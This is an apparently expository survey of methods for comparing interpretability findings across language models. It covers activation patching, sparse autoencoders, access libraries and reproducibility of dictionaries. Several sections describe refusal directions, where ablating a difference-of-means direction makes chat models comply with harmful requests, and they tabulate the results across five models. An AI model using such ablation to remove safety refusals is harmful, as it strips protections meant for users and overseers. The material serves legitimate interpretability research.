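# Comparing interpretability findings across AI models through shared access interfaces

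## What does it take to compare a finding across two models?

Interpretability research studies the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output to find out what the network represents and how it arrives at an answer. When a developer has released a language model's weights, researchers can record those numbers while the model reads a prompt, look for patterns in them, and change them to see how this affects the answer. The findings usually concern one model at a time. For instance, a research group might show that a particular pattern inside Meta's Llama governs whether the model refuses a harmful request. The group would still not know whether Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen contains the same pattern, which matters in practice because a safety tool built on the pattern may need rebuilding for each model that lacks it.

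Researchers now have common software for reading many models, common benchmarks for interpretability methods, and published sets of trained analysis tools for several model families. Each helps with a different part of comparing findings across models.

### Activations and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both sublayers read a running vector for the token, called the residual stream, and add their output to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate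 with all later ones. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one place for one token, and a site is the exact place where a researcher reads or changes it. "Layer 12" doesn't identify a site, because each layer contains several. Lieberum and colleagues read three in every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. They count from zero, so their layer 12 is the thirteenth. They give the model 26 layers, while *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 27, presumably because that count includes the token vectors that enter the first layer. If two researchers' layer numbers differ by even one, they can read different sites under the same name.

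Reading activations yields correlations. To test whether a pattern affects the output, researchers intervene on it, and three interventions recur throughout the field. Ablation removes something. If r is a direction, written as a vector of length one, then ablating it from an activation x gives

x′ = x − (x · r) r

where x · r, the projection, measures how far x extends along r. With x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Steering pushes the activation along the direction instead, x′ = x + αr, with a coefficient α that sets the strength. Patching takes an activation from one run of the model and writes it into another run. If a model refuses prompt P and answers prompt Q, patching an activation from P into the run on Q tests whether that activation carries some of the refusal.

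The refusal direction, introduced by Arditi and colleagues in 2024, is a well-studied example. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compute it in a typical way. They collect activations at a fixed token position for 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues reported that ablating this direction made chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

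### Sparse autoencoders

The refusal recipe requires a researcher to know in advance what to look for. An unsupervised search might start from single neurons, the individual units of the network, but these are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents far more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the same space (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*). A feature is a property of the input or output that the model represents, such as "this text is in French".

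A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo the overlap. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder takes an activation x with n entries and produces a much longer list f(x) with M entries. The function σ sets nearly all of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂, a weighted sum of the few columns of W_dec that correspond to nonzero entries of f(x). The columns of W_dec are the SAE's dictionary, and a latent is one dictionary entry, with its direction and activation value. For Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 16,384 and about a million latents. They use the word "latent" to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features that the model may actually have. A latent may capture a feature, part of one, or a mixture of features.

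Training has two competing goals, a small reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² and few active latents. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' activation values, which had the side effect of shrinking all of them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations for each token and zeroes the rest. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes activations below it, so the number of active latents varies by token.

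TopK and JumpReLU can keep different latents when given the same values. If four latents have values of 0.4, 3.0, 1.2 and 0.9 before selection, TopK with k = 2 keeps 3.0 and 1.2. JumpReLU with respective thresholds of 0.3, 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 keeps 0.4, 3.0 and 0.9.

Two numbers summarise how well an SAE does. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose three tokens have the two-dimensional activations (3, 1), (5, 1) and (4, 4), and the SAE rebuilds them as (3, 2), (5, 1) and (4, 3), using one, two and three latents. L0 is 2. The SAE's squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, which sum to 2. The average activation is (4, 2), and guessing it every time gives squared errors of 2, 2 and 4, which sum to 8. FVU is 2/8, or 0.25, and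 the variance explained is 0.75.

The same example shows how much a single token can change FVU. Transformers often produce massive activations, a few very large values that tend to occur on the first token. If we add a fourth token with activation (104, 2), which the SAE reconstructs perfectly, the SAE's total error is still 2, but the error of the trivial guess rises from 8 to 7,508. FVU drops from 0.25 to below 0.0003, even though the SAE reconstructs the first three tokens no better than before.

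Error figures therefore depend on the conventions used to compute them. Lieberum and colleagues leave out padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text when they compute FVU. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to length one before they measure error, which stops a few long vectors from dominating the total. Both groups divide by the error of predicting the mean, so their figures look alike, but the figures do not measure quite the same thing.

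A transcoder is a sparse network built like an SAE, but it predicts a sublayer's output from that sublayer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation it is given. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task.

### Why the coordinates do not line up

Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B can't be compared in the crudest way, by putting their activations side by side, because the activations differ in length. Gemma's residual stream activations have 2,304 entries, and Llama's have 4,096, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The angle between a direction in one model's space and a direction in the other's is therefore undefined.

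Equal width would not help much. The meaning of an activation's 500th coordinate depends on the model's random initialization, so there is no reason to expect two models with 4,096 coordinates each to use them the same way. The numbering of SAE latents is even more arbitrary. If the rows of an SAE's encoder are shuffled, along with their biases and thresholds, and the decoder's columns are shuffled in the same order, the SAE produces exactly the same reconstructions with its latents renumbered. Latent 500 in a Gemma dictionary therefore has no relation to latent 500 in a Llama dictionary.

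Comparing a finding across two models requires something that both models share, which in practice is text. Researchers can give both models the same prompts and check which activations rise and fall together, or change an activation in each model and check whether the effects match. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) transferred a refusal direction from one architecture to another by fitting a rotation to both models' activations on the same prompts. A detector transferred this way stopped working when they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts.

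### Access, measurement, finding

Suppose model A has a refusal direction at layer 12, and we want to know whether model B has one too. This comparison has three requirements. Access is comparable if the same code reads the same site in both models. Measurements are comparable if the same number stands for the same quantity, under the same conventions. Findings are comparable if both models contain the same feature or circuit. A comparison can meet the first requirement but not the second, or the first two but not the third.

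Access is the easiest of these to solve, because software can supply much of it. GPT-2 and Llama store their layers under different names, but with the *nnterp* library (Dumas, 2025), the same line of code can fetch the output of a given layer in either. However, the same layer number may not be the right place to look in both models. Joad and colleagues ablated a direction taken from layer 12 in Llama 3 8B, and a search on held-out prompts led them to layer 20 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 14 in Qwen 7B. The best token position differed as well. "The same site" could mean the same layer number, the same fraction of the model's depth, or the place where the effect is strongest, and the researcher has to choose which meaning to use.

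Even once the sites are settled, measurements from two models may not be comparable, partly because their scales can differ. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) extracted refusal directions from five models and measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along each one. The gap was 7 in Mistral 7B and roughly 18,500 in Gemma 3 27B. A steering coefficient of 10 would be a large change for Mistral but a tiny one for Gemma, so they set each model's coefficient in proportion to its gap.

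The outcome also needs a common measure, and papers do not yet measure "refusal rate" in the same way. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge the responses, with instructions to count an answer wrapped in disclaimers as compliance. Joad and colleagues used a classifier called WildGuard. He and colleagues, who steered Qwen3 models with SAE latents, counted any response containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal. A response that apologises and then gives the instructions would count as a refusal under the phrase list but as compliance under the Claude judge. If one paper reports a drop in refusal for model A and another reports none for model B, the difference may come entirely from the scoring.

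Gupta and colleagues come close to holding the measurement fixed. They used one set of prompts, one judge, one rule for choosing the layer and one way of scaling the intervention in all five models. The results still diverge:

| Model | Layer chosen | Harmful requests refused, before → after ablation | Harmless requests refused after adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 26 of 32 | 68% → 33% | 41% (half the outputs were degenerate) |
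| Mistral 7B | 26 of 32 | 49% → 33% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67 of 80 | 71% → 59% | 24% |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 of 40 | 78% → 94% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51 of 62 | 66% → 100% | 1% |

Removing the refusal direction lowers refusal in three of the models and raises it in the other two. The Gemma figure comes from a corrected version of the direction, because removing the raw one wrecked the model's output. Removing a random direction changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points, so these changes are not a general effect of disturbing the model. On this evidence, the claim that removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing holds for only some models, even when the procedure is the same.

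Qwen3 and Gemma 3 may still have a refusal direction. The layer used for each model was the one where the average harmful and average harmless activations were furthest apart. This rule tends to select layers with large activations, and in every model it selected one 81 to 84 per cent of the way through. Other researchers have found good directions much earlier. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports the cleanest separation in Llama 3.1 8B at layers 11 and 17 of 32, and steering away from the layer 11 direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent.

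Gupta and colleagues also ran a standard check that removing a direction leaves the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Only Command R passed at the chosen layer. In Qwen3, four of the 21 candidate layers would have passed, but the rule for choosing a layer led to none of them. In Gemma 3, no candidate layer passed. So the Qwen3 result may well reflect the choice of layer more than the model, while the Gemma 3 result is harder to explain that way. Using the same procedure on every model makes the numbers comparable, but that procedure can be a poor fit for some of the models.

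A positive answer would also need care, because one model can have several refusal directions. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal and related behaviour, including declining to help with crimes, to attempt requests beyond the model's abilities, and to answer incomplete questions. Within Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, yet steering along any of them raised refusal in much the same way. Since 11 distinct directions in one model can all pass the steering test, finding a direction in Llama and one in Gemma that both pass it doesn't show that they are the same feature. They might respond to different prompts or produce different kinds of refusal. Universality, the claim that separately trained models learn the same features, requires a closer match than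 passing the same steering test.

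## What does a common interface standardise, and does it return the same numbers?

Comparing findings across models first requires comparable access, and the main obstacle to that is naming. Most researchers load open models through Hugging Face's transformers library, which implements each architecture separately, with different names for the parts. GPT-2's list of layers is `transformer.h` and Llama's is `model.layers`, so a script written for GPT-2 stops with an error on Llama even when the experiment is the same. An access interface, the software researchers use to read or change activations, can hide these differences.

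### Rewriting models or wrapping them

TransformerLens originally gave models a common interface by converting each model's weights to fit one general implementation of a transformer. Every model then had the same hooks, which are named points where a researcher's own function can read or replace an activation. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that each new architecture took maintainers significant work to add, and that any divergence from the Hugging Face version was "a latent source of bugs".

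NNsight wraps a model's original implementation instead of replacing it. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch operations on the inputs and outputs of any part of the model, and NNsight records them as an intervention graph before anything runs (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). "Getters" in the graph copy values out of the model's computation, and "setters" put values back in. The intervention graph and the model's own computation graph can't form a loop when combined, so an experiment can't read layer 10 and write the result into layer 5 of the same run. In one example from the paper, a setter fixes three MLP neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the", and the model continues with "lie".

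Because the graph is separate from the model, a researcher can save it or send it elsewhere. Adding `remote=True` sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps open-weight models loaded on a shared cluster. NDIF runs many researchers' graphs on one copy of each model, and it permits only a fixed list of operations so that the experiments can't interfere with each other. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' timing tests, setup on NDIF took almost no time because the service had already loaded the models. Communication with the server added a roughly constant delay to each patching experiment, but experiments on models of about 3 billion parameters or more still ran faster on NDIF than on a researcher's own cluster node.

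Hosting also affects which models researchers can compare. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25 per cent. NDIF makes larger models available to groups that can't run them themselves, but it doesn't give access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude.

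A third library, pyvene, works at a higher level. The researcher writes a configuration that lists the sites and the type of intervention, and pyvene attaches the corresponding hooks. It can also run on top of NNsight.

The contrast between rewriting and wrapping has since narrowed. In April 2026, TransformerLens 3.0 introduced TransformerBridge, which keeps the Hugging Face implementation and uses an adapter for each architecture to attach the usual hooks. According to Larson, it supported 48 architectures at release, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. The rewritten models remain available through version 3, but the maintainers have deprecated them. Results from earlier versions of TransformerLens came from the rewritten models, which matters for anyone trying to reproduce them.

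### The same patch on GPT-2 and Llama

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activation after layer 5 carries information about which country a prompt mentions. They record that activation at the last token of "The capital of England is" and write it into a run on "The capital of France is". If "London" gains on "Paris" as the next word, the activation carried some of the information. With NNsight and GPT-2's native names, the experiment looks like this:

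```
with gpt2.trace("The capital of England is"):
    saved = gpt2.transformer.h[5].output[0][:, -1].save()

with gpt2.trace("The capital of France is"):
    gpt2.transformer.h[5].output[0][:, -1] = saved
    scores = gpt2.lm_head.output.save()
```

The first `[0]` is there because GPT-2's layers return a tuple, a short list of results, with the activations in first place. `[:, -1]` then selects the last token of every prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, under versions of the transformers library before 4.54, the researcher has to change the path to the layer:

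```
with llama.trace("The capital of England is"):
    saved = llama.model.layers[5].output[0][:, -1].save()

with llama.trace("The capital of France is"):
    llama.model.layers[5].output[0][:, -1] = saved
    scores = llama.lm_head.output.save()
```

nnterp, the wrapper around NNsight that the previous section mentioned, renames the modules when it loads a model. One function then serves both:

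```
def patch(model, layer):
    with model.trace("The capital of England is"):
        saved = model.layers_output[layer][:, -1].save()
    with model.trace("The capital of France is"):
        model.layers_output[layer][:, -1] = saved
        scores = model.logits.save()
    return scores[:, -1]

patch(StandardizedTransformer("openai-community/gpt2"), 5)
patch(StandardizedTransformer("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B"), 5)
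```

The two calls run the same operations, but at different relative depths. The output of layer 5 is halfway through the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and less than a fifth of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32.

Token positions can also differ between models. Llama's tokenizer puts a special token at the start of the text and GPT-2's doesn't, so "France" is at position 3 in GPT-2 and position 4 in Llama, counting from zero. A script that read position 3 in both models would compare "France" in GPT-2 with "of" in Llama. The example avoids this problem by counting from the end.

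nnterp's common names also cover only part of a model. They reach the inputs and outputs of layers, attention sublayers and MLPs, and for some models the attention probabilities, which are the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Dumas lists the queries, keys and values inside attention and the activations inside the MLP as future work. A researcher who needs those has to use the native names through NNsight, or TransformerLens, which has hooks for them.

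### The update that broke experiments silently

In version 4.54 of the transformers library, Llama and Qwen layers began to return the activation array directly instead of a tuple. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Hugging Face's *release notes* (2025), dated 25 July, are labelled as containing breaking changes and describe an effort to slim down the library.

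The Llama script above shows how this can happen. Before the update, `output[0]` took the activations out of a tuple. Now `output` is the activation array itself, so `[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch, and `[:, -1]` selects the last coordinate of every token instead of the last token. With a six-token prompt, `saved` now holds six numbers instead of 4,096.

Both prompts have six tokens, so the script writes the six numbers into the second run without an error. But the patch changes only one of the 4,096 coordinates at each token. The output will probably barely change, and the researcher may conclude that layer 5 carries no information about the country. The same script still works on GPT-2, so the update could create an apparent difference between the two models.

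nnterp's `layers_output` gives the array in either case, and Dumas says that the library's loading tests caught the change on the day of the release. The tests check four things:

- Each module's output has the expected shape.
- The attention probabilities for each token sum to 1, if the researcher has enabled them.
- An intervention changes the model's output.
- Skipping layers preserves causality, meaning that later tokens don't influence earlier ones.

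Dumas describes these tests as "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees", and says they may miss subtle bugs in identifying modules. Attention probabilities are a particular weak point because, according to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, a model might transform them again after nnterp reads them and before the model uses them. nnterp warns users when no one has run its tests with their versions of NNsight and transformers.

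A shape test can't distinguish two sites whose activations have the same shape. For example, the output of an attention sublayer and the residual stream after that output is added are different vectors of equal length. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the hook `attn.hook_out` as the replacement for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`, the older names for these two sites. A reader can't tell from the list which vector the hook returns.

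The number of models nnterp covers depends on how one counts. Dumas gives 16 architecture families in the abstract and 21 in the body, and the appendix lists 26 tested model classes, some of which belong to the same family. A January 2026 copy of the repository's README gives no count. At the time of the paper, support for attention probabilities was unfinished for four of the 26 classes.

### Why identical code can return different numbers

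Small differences are normal even when two programs read the same site in the same model. Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which a program adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives typical sizes for the largest difference between TransformerBridge and the original Hugging Face model:

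| Number format | Attention implementation | Normal difference |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Eager | Below 0.00005 |
| 32-bit | SDPA | Below 0.0005 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | Eager | Below 0.01 |

Eager attention computes the attention probabilities as a separate step, so a researcher can read them. SDPA is a faster PyTorch routine that doesn't expose the probabilities, so nnterp switches the model to eager attention when a researcher asks for them. The two routines add numbers in a different order, so switching can slightly change the model's other values.

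These differences are too small to matter for most findings, but text generation can amplify them. If two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a difference of 0.01 can change which one the model picks, and the text diverges from there. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a tiny error can also change which experts process it. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports tests on one such model, Mixtral, in half precision, where the error in the output scores had a standard deviation of around 0.002. It recommends unprocessed weights or a more precise number format.

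A small difference can also come from a bug. The TransformerLens developers recommend checking for this by running both versions in 64-bit arithmetic, which shrinks rounding noise by about eight orders of magnitude but leaves the effect of a bug roughly the same size.

Most of the bugs on their list are details of an architecture that an adapter or a rewritten model gets wrong. Gemma scales its token vectors before the first layer, and Gemma 2 and 3 can cap the size of their output scores. If the code omits either step, every name and shape is still correct but the numbers are wrong. Llama models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, by angles that depend on a setting called the rotary base. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.8.1 set the correct base for Llama 3.1, which implies that earlier versions ran those models with the wrong one.

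TransformerLens now checks for such errors with a verification suite that compares each adapter's output with that of the underlying Hugging Face model. Wrapping the original code also makes errors less likely, because the adapter no longer has to reproduce every calculation.

### Preprocessed weights

Larger differences can come from preprocessing that TransformerLens applied on purpose. Its older loading function changed the weights by default so that some analyses would be easier, while leaving the predictions the same. One of these changes concerns LayerNorm, a step that normalizes a vector to n, multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. The next sublayer then multiplies the result by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. TransformerLens moved γ and β into that next step:

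W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = W′n + b′, with W′ = W diag(γ) and b′ = Wβ + b

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Take n = (1, −1), γ = (2, 0.5), β = (0, 1), W = (1, 2) and b = 0. The original model produces (2, 0.5) after LayerNorm, and the next step turns this into 2 + 1 = 3. The processed model produces (1, −1) at the same site, and with W′ = (2, 1) and b′ = 2 the next step also gives 3. The two models always make the same predictions, but a researcher who reads the activation after LayerNorm gets different vectors from them.

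A second change subtracted the mean from everything that a layer writes to the residual stream. GPT-2's LayerNorm removes the mean anyway, so the predictions stay the same, but the activations change. For example, (5, 1, 3) becomes (2, −2, 0), and its length falls from about 5.9 to 2.8. A steering coefficient chosen for one version would be too strong or too weak for the other, and an SAE trained on one would receive unfamiliar inputs from the other. Llama's normalization doesn't subtract the mean, so this change would alter its predictions.

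TransformerBridge loads the raw weights, and the researcher has to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` to get the processing that older scripts got by default. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the processed weights for direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component contributes to the score of a given word, and the raw weights for matching Hugging Face's output. If a paper mentions only TransformerLens, a reader can't tell whether the activations came from raw or processed weights. Someone who updates an old script by changing only the loading line will switch from processed to raw activations without an error message.

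Compatibility mode also has exceptions for some architectures. The hook `hook_attn_in` reads the residual stream before normalization in most models, but after attention in OLMo 2, which places its normalization elsewhere in the layer.

### Special tokens and padding

Interfaces can also differ in the input they give the model. TransformerLens has a setting for adding a special token at the start, and its developers advise checking each model's tokenizer, because models with the same architecture can follow different rules for this token. An extra token changes what every later token can attend to. It also changes which token comes first, and the first token often has massive activations, so the effect on an average or variance can be far larger than rounding error.

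Batching prompts raises a related problem. To process prompts of different lengths together, software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, which the model should ignore. In the bug report *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, the user louislichen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave different results for prompts in a batch than for the same prompts run one at a time. A fix proposed for TransformerLens solved the problem for the plain model, but the differences returned when louislichen added transcoders. This is a single report, but running a few prompts both ways is a quick check.

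### Packaging a whole experiment

Someone who wants to repeat a study needs its prompts, scoring code and order of steps, as well as a way to read and change activations. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that packages all of these as a pipeline, using nnterp and NNsight to access the model.

Each step in a Murano pipeline declares which named results it needs and which it produces. One step might load prompts, another record activations, and a third patch an attention head and store the new output scores. Before running a step, Murano checks that its inputs exist and have the declared type, but it doesn't check the type of its outputs. All steps use the same format to refer to places in the model. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3` means attention head 3 in layer 5. A step that finds important heads can then pass their addresses to one that ablates them.

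Bayat Makou and colleagues reproduced parts of two studies. In the first, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. They identified three "name mover" heads that promote the right answer, Mary, and two "negative mover" heads that suppress it. The Murano pipeline replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on a corrupted prompt and measured the change in the gap between Mary's score and John's. As expected, replacing the name movers caused the three largest decreases, and replacing the negative movers caused the two largest increases.

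Other results in the reproduction were more mixed. Wang and colleagues also described heads that influence where the name movers attend. Patching this influence through two of the three name movers lowered the score gap by 28.9 and 22.8 per cent of the difference between the normal and corrupted prompts, but patching it through the third raised the gap by 4.9 per cent. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages, the gap rose from 3.484 to 3.520, so that test gives no evidence that the model needs these heads to prefer the right name.

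The second study, by Marks and Tegmark in 2024, found a direction in Llama 2 13B that separates true statements from false ones. The new pipeline computed the direction from the difference between average activations, then added it to false statements or subtracted it from true ones. The score below is the share of the original gap between true and false statements that the intervention covered:

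| Intervention | Marks and Tegmark | Murano |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Subtract it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell true from false statements and compared 24 accuracy figures with the originals. The largest difference was 10.53 percentage points. Rounding errors of the size TransformerLens measured are unlikely to explain that gap. The choice of samples or training settings might explain it, but the researchers didn't test alternatives, so the cause is unknown.

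### Moving a study to another model

Both reproductions used the same model as the original study, so they are evidence that a packaged experiment can be rerun, but little evidence that it can be ported to another model. The search for name movers would be easy to port, since the same pipeline could patch every head of another supported model in turn. But the heads found in one model wouldn't identify the name movers in another. The strongest name mover in GPT-2 small is head 9 in layer 9, and head 9 in layer 9 of Llama has no particular relation to it.

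To rerun a study exactly, a researcher needs more than the pipeline: the library versions, the number format, the attention implementation, the treatment of special tokens and padding, and any processing of the weights. An intervention graph or a Murano pipeline records the operations, but the same operations can give different results if these settings change. NDIF removes some of this variation while its deployment stays the same, because everyone who uses a hosted model runs the same copy.

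Automatic checks are most useful for catching clear-cut errors, such as a wrong shape, a missing input or a mismatch with the Hugging Face output. They can't determine which layer of Llama to compare with layer 5 of GPT-2, and they don't put the two models' activations on a common scale.

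## Do two dictionaries trained on the same model agree?

Researchers need to know the match rate between two dictionaries of the same model before they can interpret a match rate between two models. SAE training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and another on Gemma 2 9B, and finds counterparts in Gemma for 25 per cent of Llama's latents. If two SAEs trained on Llama share only 30 per cent of their latents, the 25 per cent figure is little evidence that the two models mostly represent different things.

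### Counting shared latents

Two dictionaries trained at the same site describe the same activation space, so a researcher can compare their directions by angle, which isn't possible between Llama and Gemma. For each latent in dictionary A, the researcher finds the latent in dictionary B whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with it. The A latent counts as shared if that similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees).

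Take two dictionaries of four latents each, with these cosine similarities:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| a2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| a3 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| a4 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Three of the four latents in A have a best match of at least 0.7, so 75 per cent of A is shared. But a2 and a3 have the same best match, b2, so only two of the four latents in B, b1 and b2, have a counterpart in A, and 50 per cent of B is shared.

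The Hungarian algorithm avoids this asymmetry. It gives every latent exactly one partner, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity. Here it pairs a1 with b1, a2 with b2, a3 with b3 and a4 with b4. Only the first two pairs reach 0.7, so the score is again 50 per cent. Another common score, the mean max cosine, averages the best matches without a threshold. For A it is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.55) / 4 = 0.80.

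Some researchers also compare the encoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean max cosine and the fraction of latents above 0.7, but calls a latent "shared" only if it has the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings and both similarities are above 0.7. If the encoder directions of a2 and b2 had a similarity of only 0.6, the shared fraction in the example would fall to 25 per cent. The same two dictionaries can be 75, 50 or 25 per cent shared, depending on the definition.

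### Same data, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much a dictionary depends on its seed, using the strict definition, with encoders and decoders. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the initial weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. A larger pair, with about 131,000 latents each on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

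The similarities of the matched pairs fell into a high group and a low group, so most latents had either a close counterpart in the other run or none. Latents without a counterpart were less interpretable on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to fragments inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss features that a researcher would recognise as real.

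Extra runs recover some of the missing latents, but slowly. After Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Agreement was lower with wider dictionaries or more active latents per token, and higher with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on the sum of the activation values agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries found that those trained on GPT-2 from different seeds shared more than 90 per cent of their latents. Researchers therefore can't use the 30 per cent found for Llama 3 8B as a baseline for other setups.

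### Training length and chance

The amount of training data has an especially large effect on agreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared them with references trained on 500 million for the same number of optimization steps. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2 per cent of latents had a strict match in the reference with 5 million activations, and 29 per cent with 50 million. The SAE trained on 5 million still reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary's latents would stay the same with more data.

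A similarity score also needs to be compared with chance. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but the best match among thousands has a similarity well above zero. Liu calculated this chance value in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*. In a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations, trained on arithmetic, the mean max cosine between seeds eventually reached 0.73. This was 2.44 times the chance value, which was therefore about 0.30. Chance matches are weaker in larger spaces, and the agreement Liu measured in Pythia 410M was 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance value.

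*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (ICML 2026) compares every stability score with that of random dictionaries. In its low-compute experiments, decoder similarity stayed within 1.5 per cent of the random value even though reconstruction appeared to have converged. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement lagged behind on when latents activate and what effects they have. This lag matters because comparisons between models usually match latents by their activations.

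Chance is much less of a problem for the 0.7 threshold in models of ordinary size. Among 16,384 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space, the best match for a given direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.08. A shared fraction of 30 per cent is therefore far above chance in Gemma 2 2B, although a mean max cosine of 0.30 might not be far above chance in a small model.

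### Why the most important latents can be the least reproducible

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in many models the latents that matter most to the model are less likely to recur across runs than latents in general. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten models, usually with five seeds per model. They then removed one latent at a time from the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. In five models, they report that the 50 latents with the largest effects had sharing rates of 5 to 11 per cent, against 47 to 63 per cent for the whole dictionary. (Their breakdown by model gives a slightly wider range for the top 50, from 4 to 13 per cent.) These rates compare decoders only, so they aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's.

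The cause is massive activations, which make the residual stream vary far more along one direction, the first principal component (PC1), than along any other. In the middle layers, PC1 accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance. SAE training minimises squared error, so an SAE has to reconstruct PC1 accurately before anything else has much effect on the loss.

A dictionary can reconstruct the same activation in many ways. Suppose a token's activation is (100, 0, 0), with PC1 as the first axis. One latent with direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 100 would reconstruct it exactly. So would two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of 83.3, because their second components cancel. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their activations are, so it doesn't favor the single latent as long as the limit leaves room for two.

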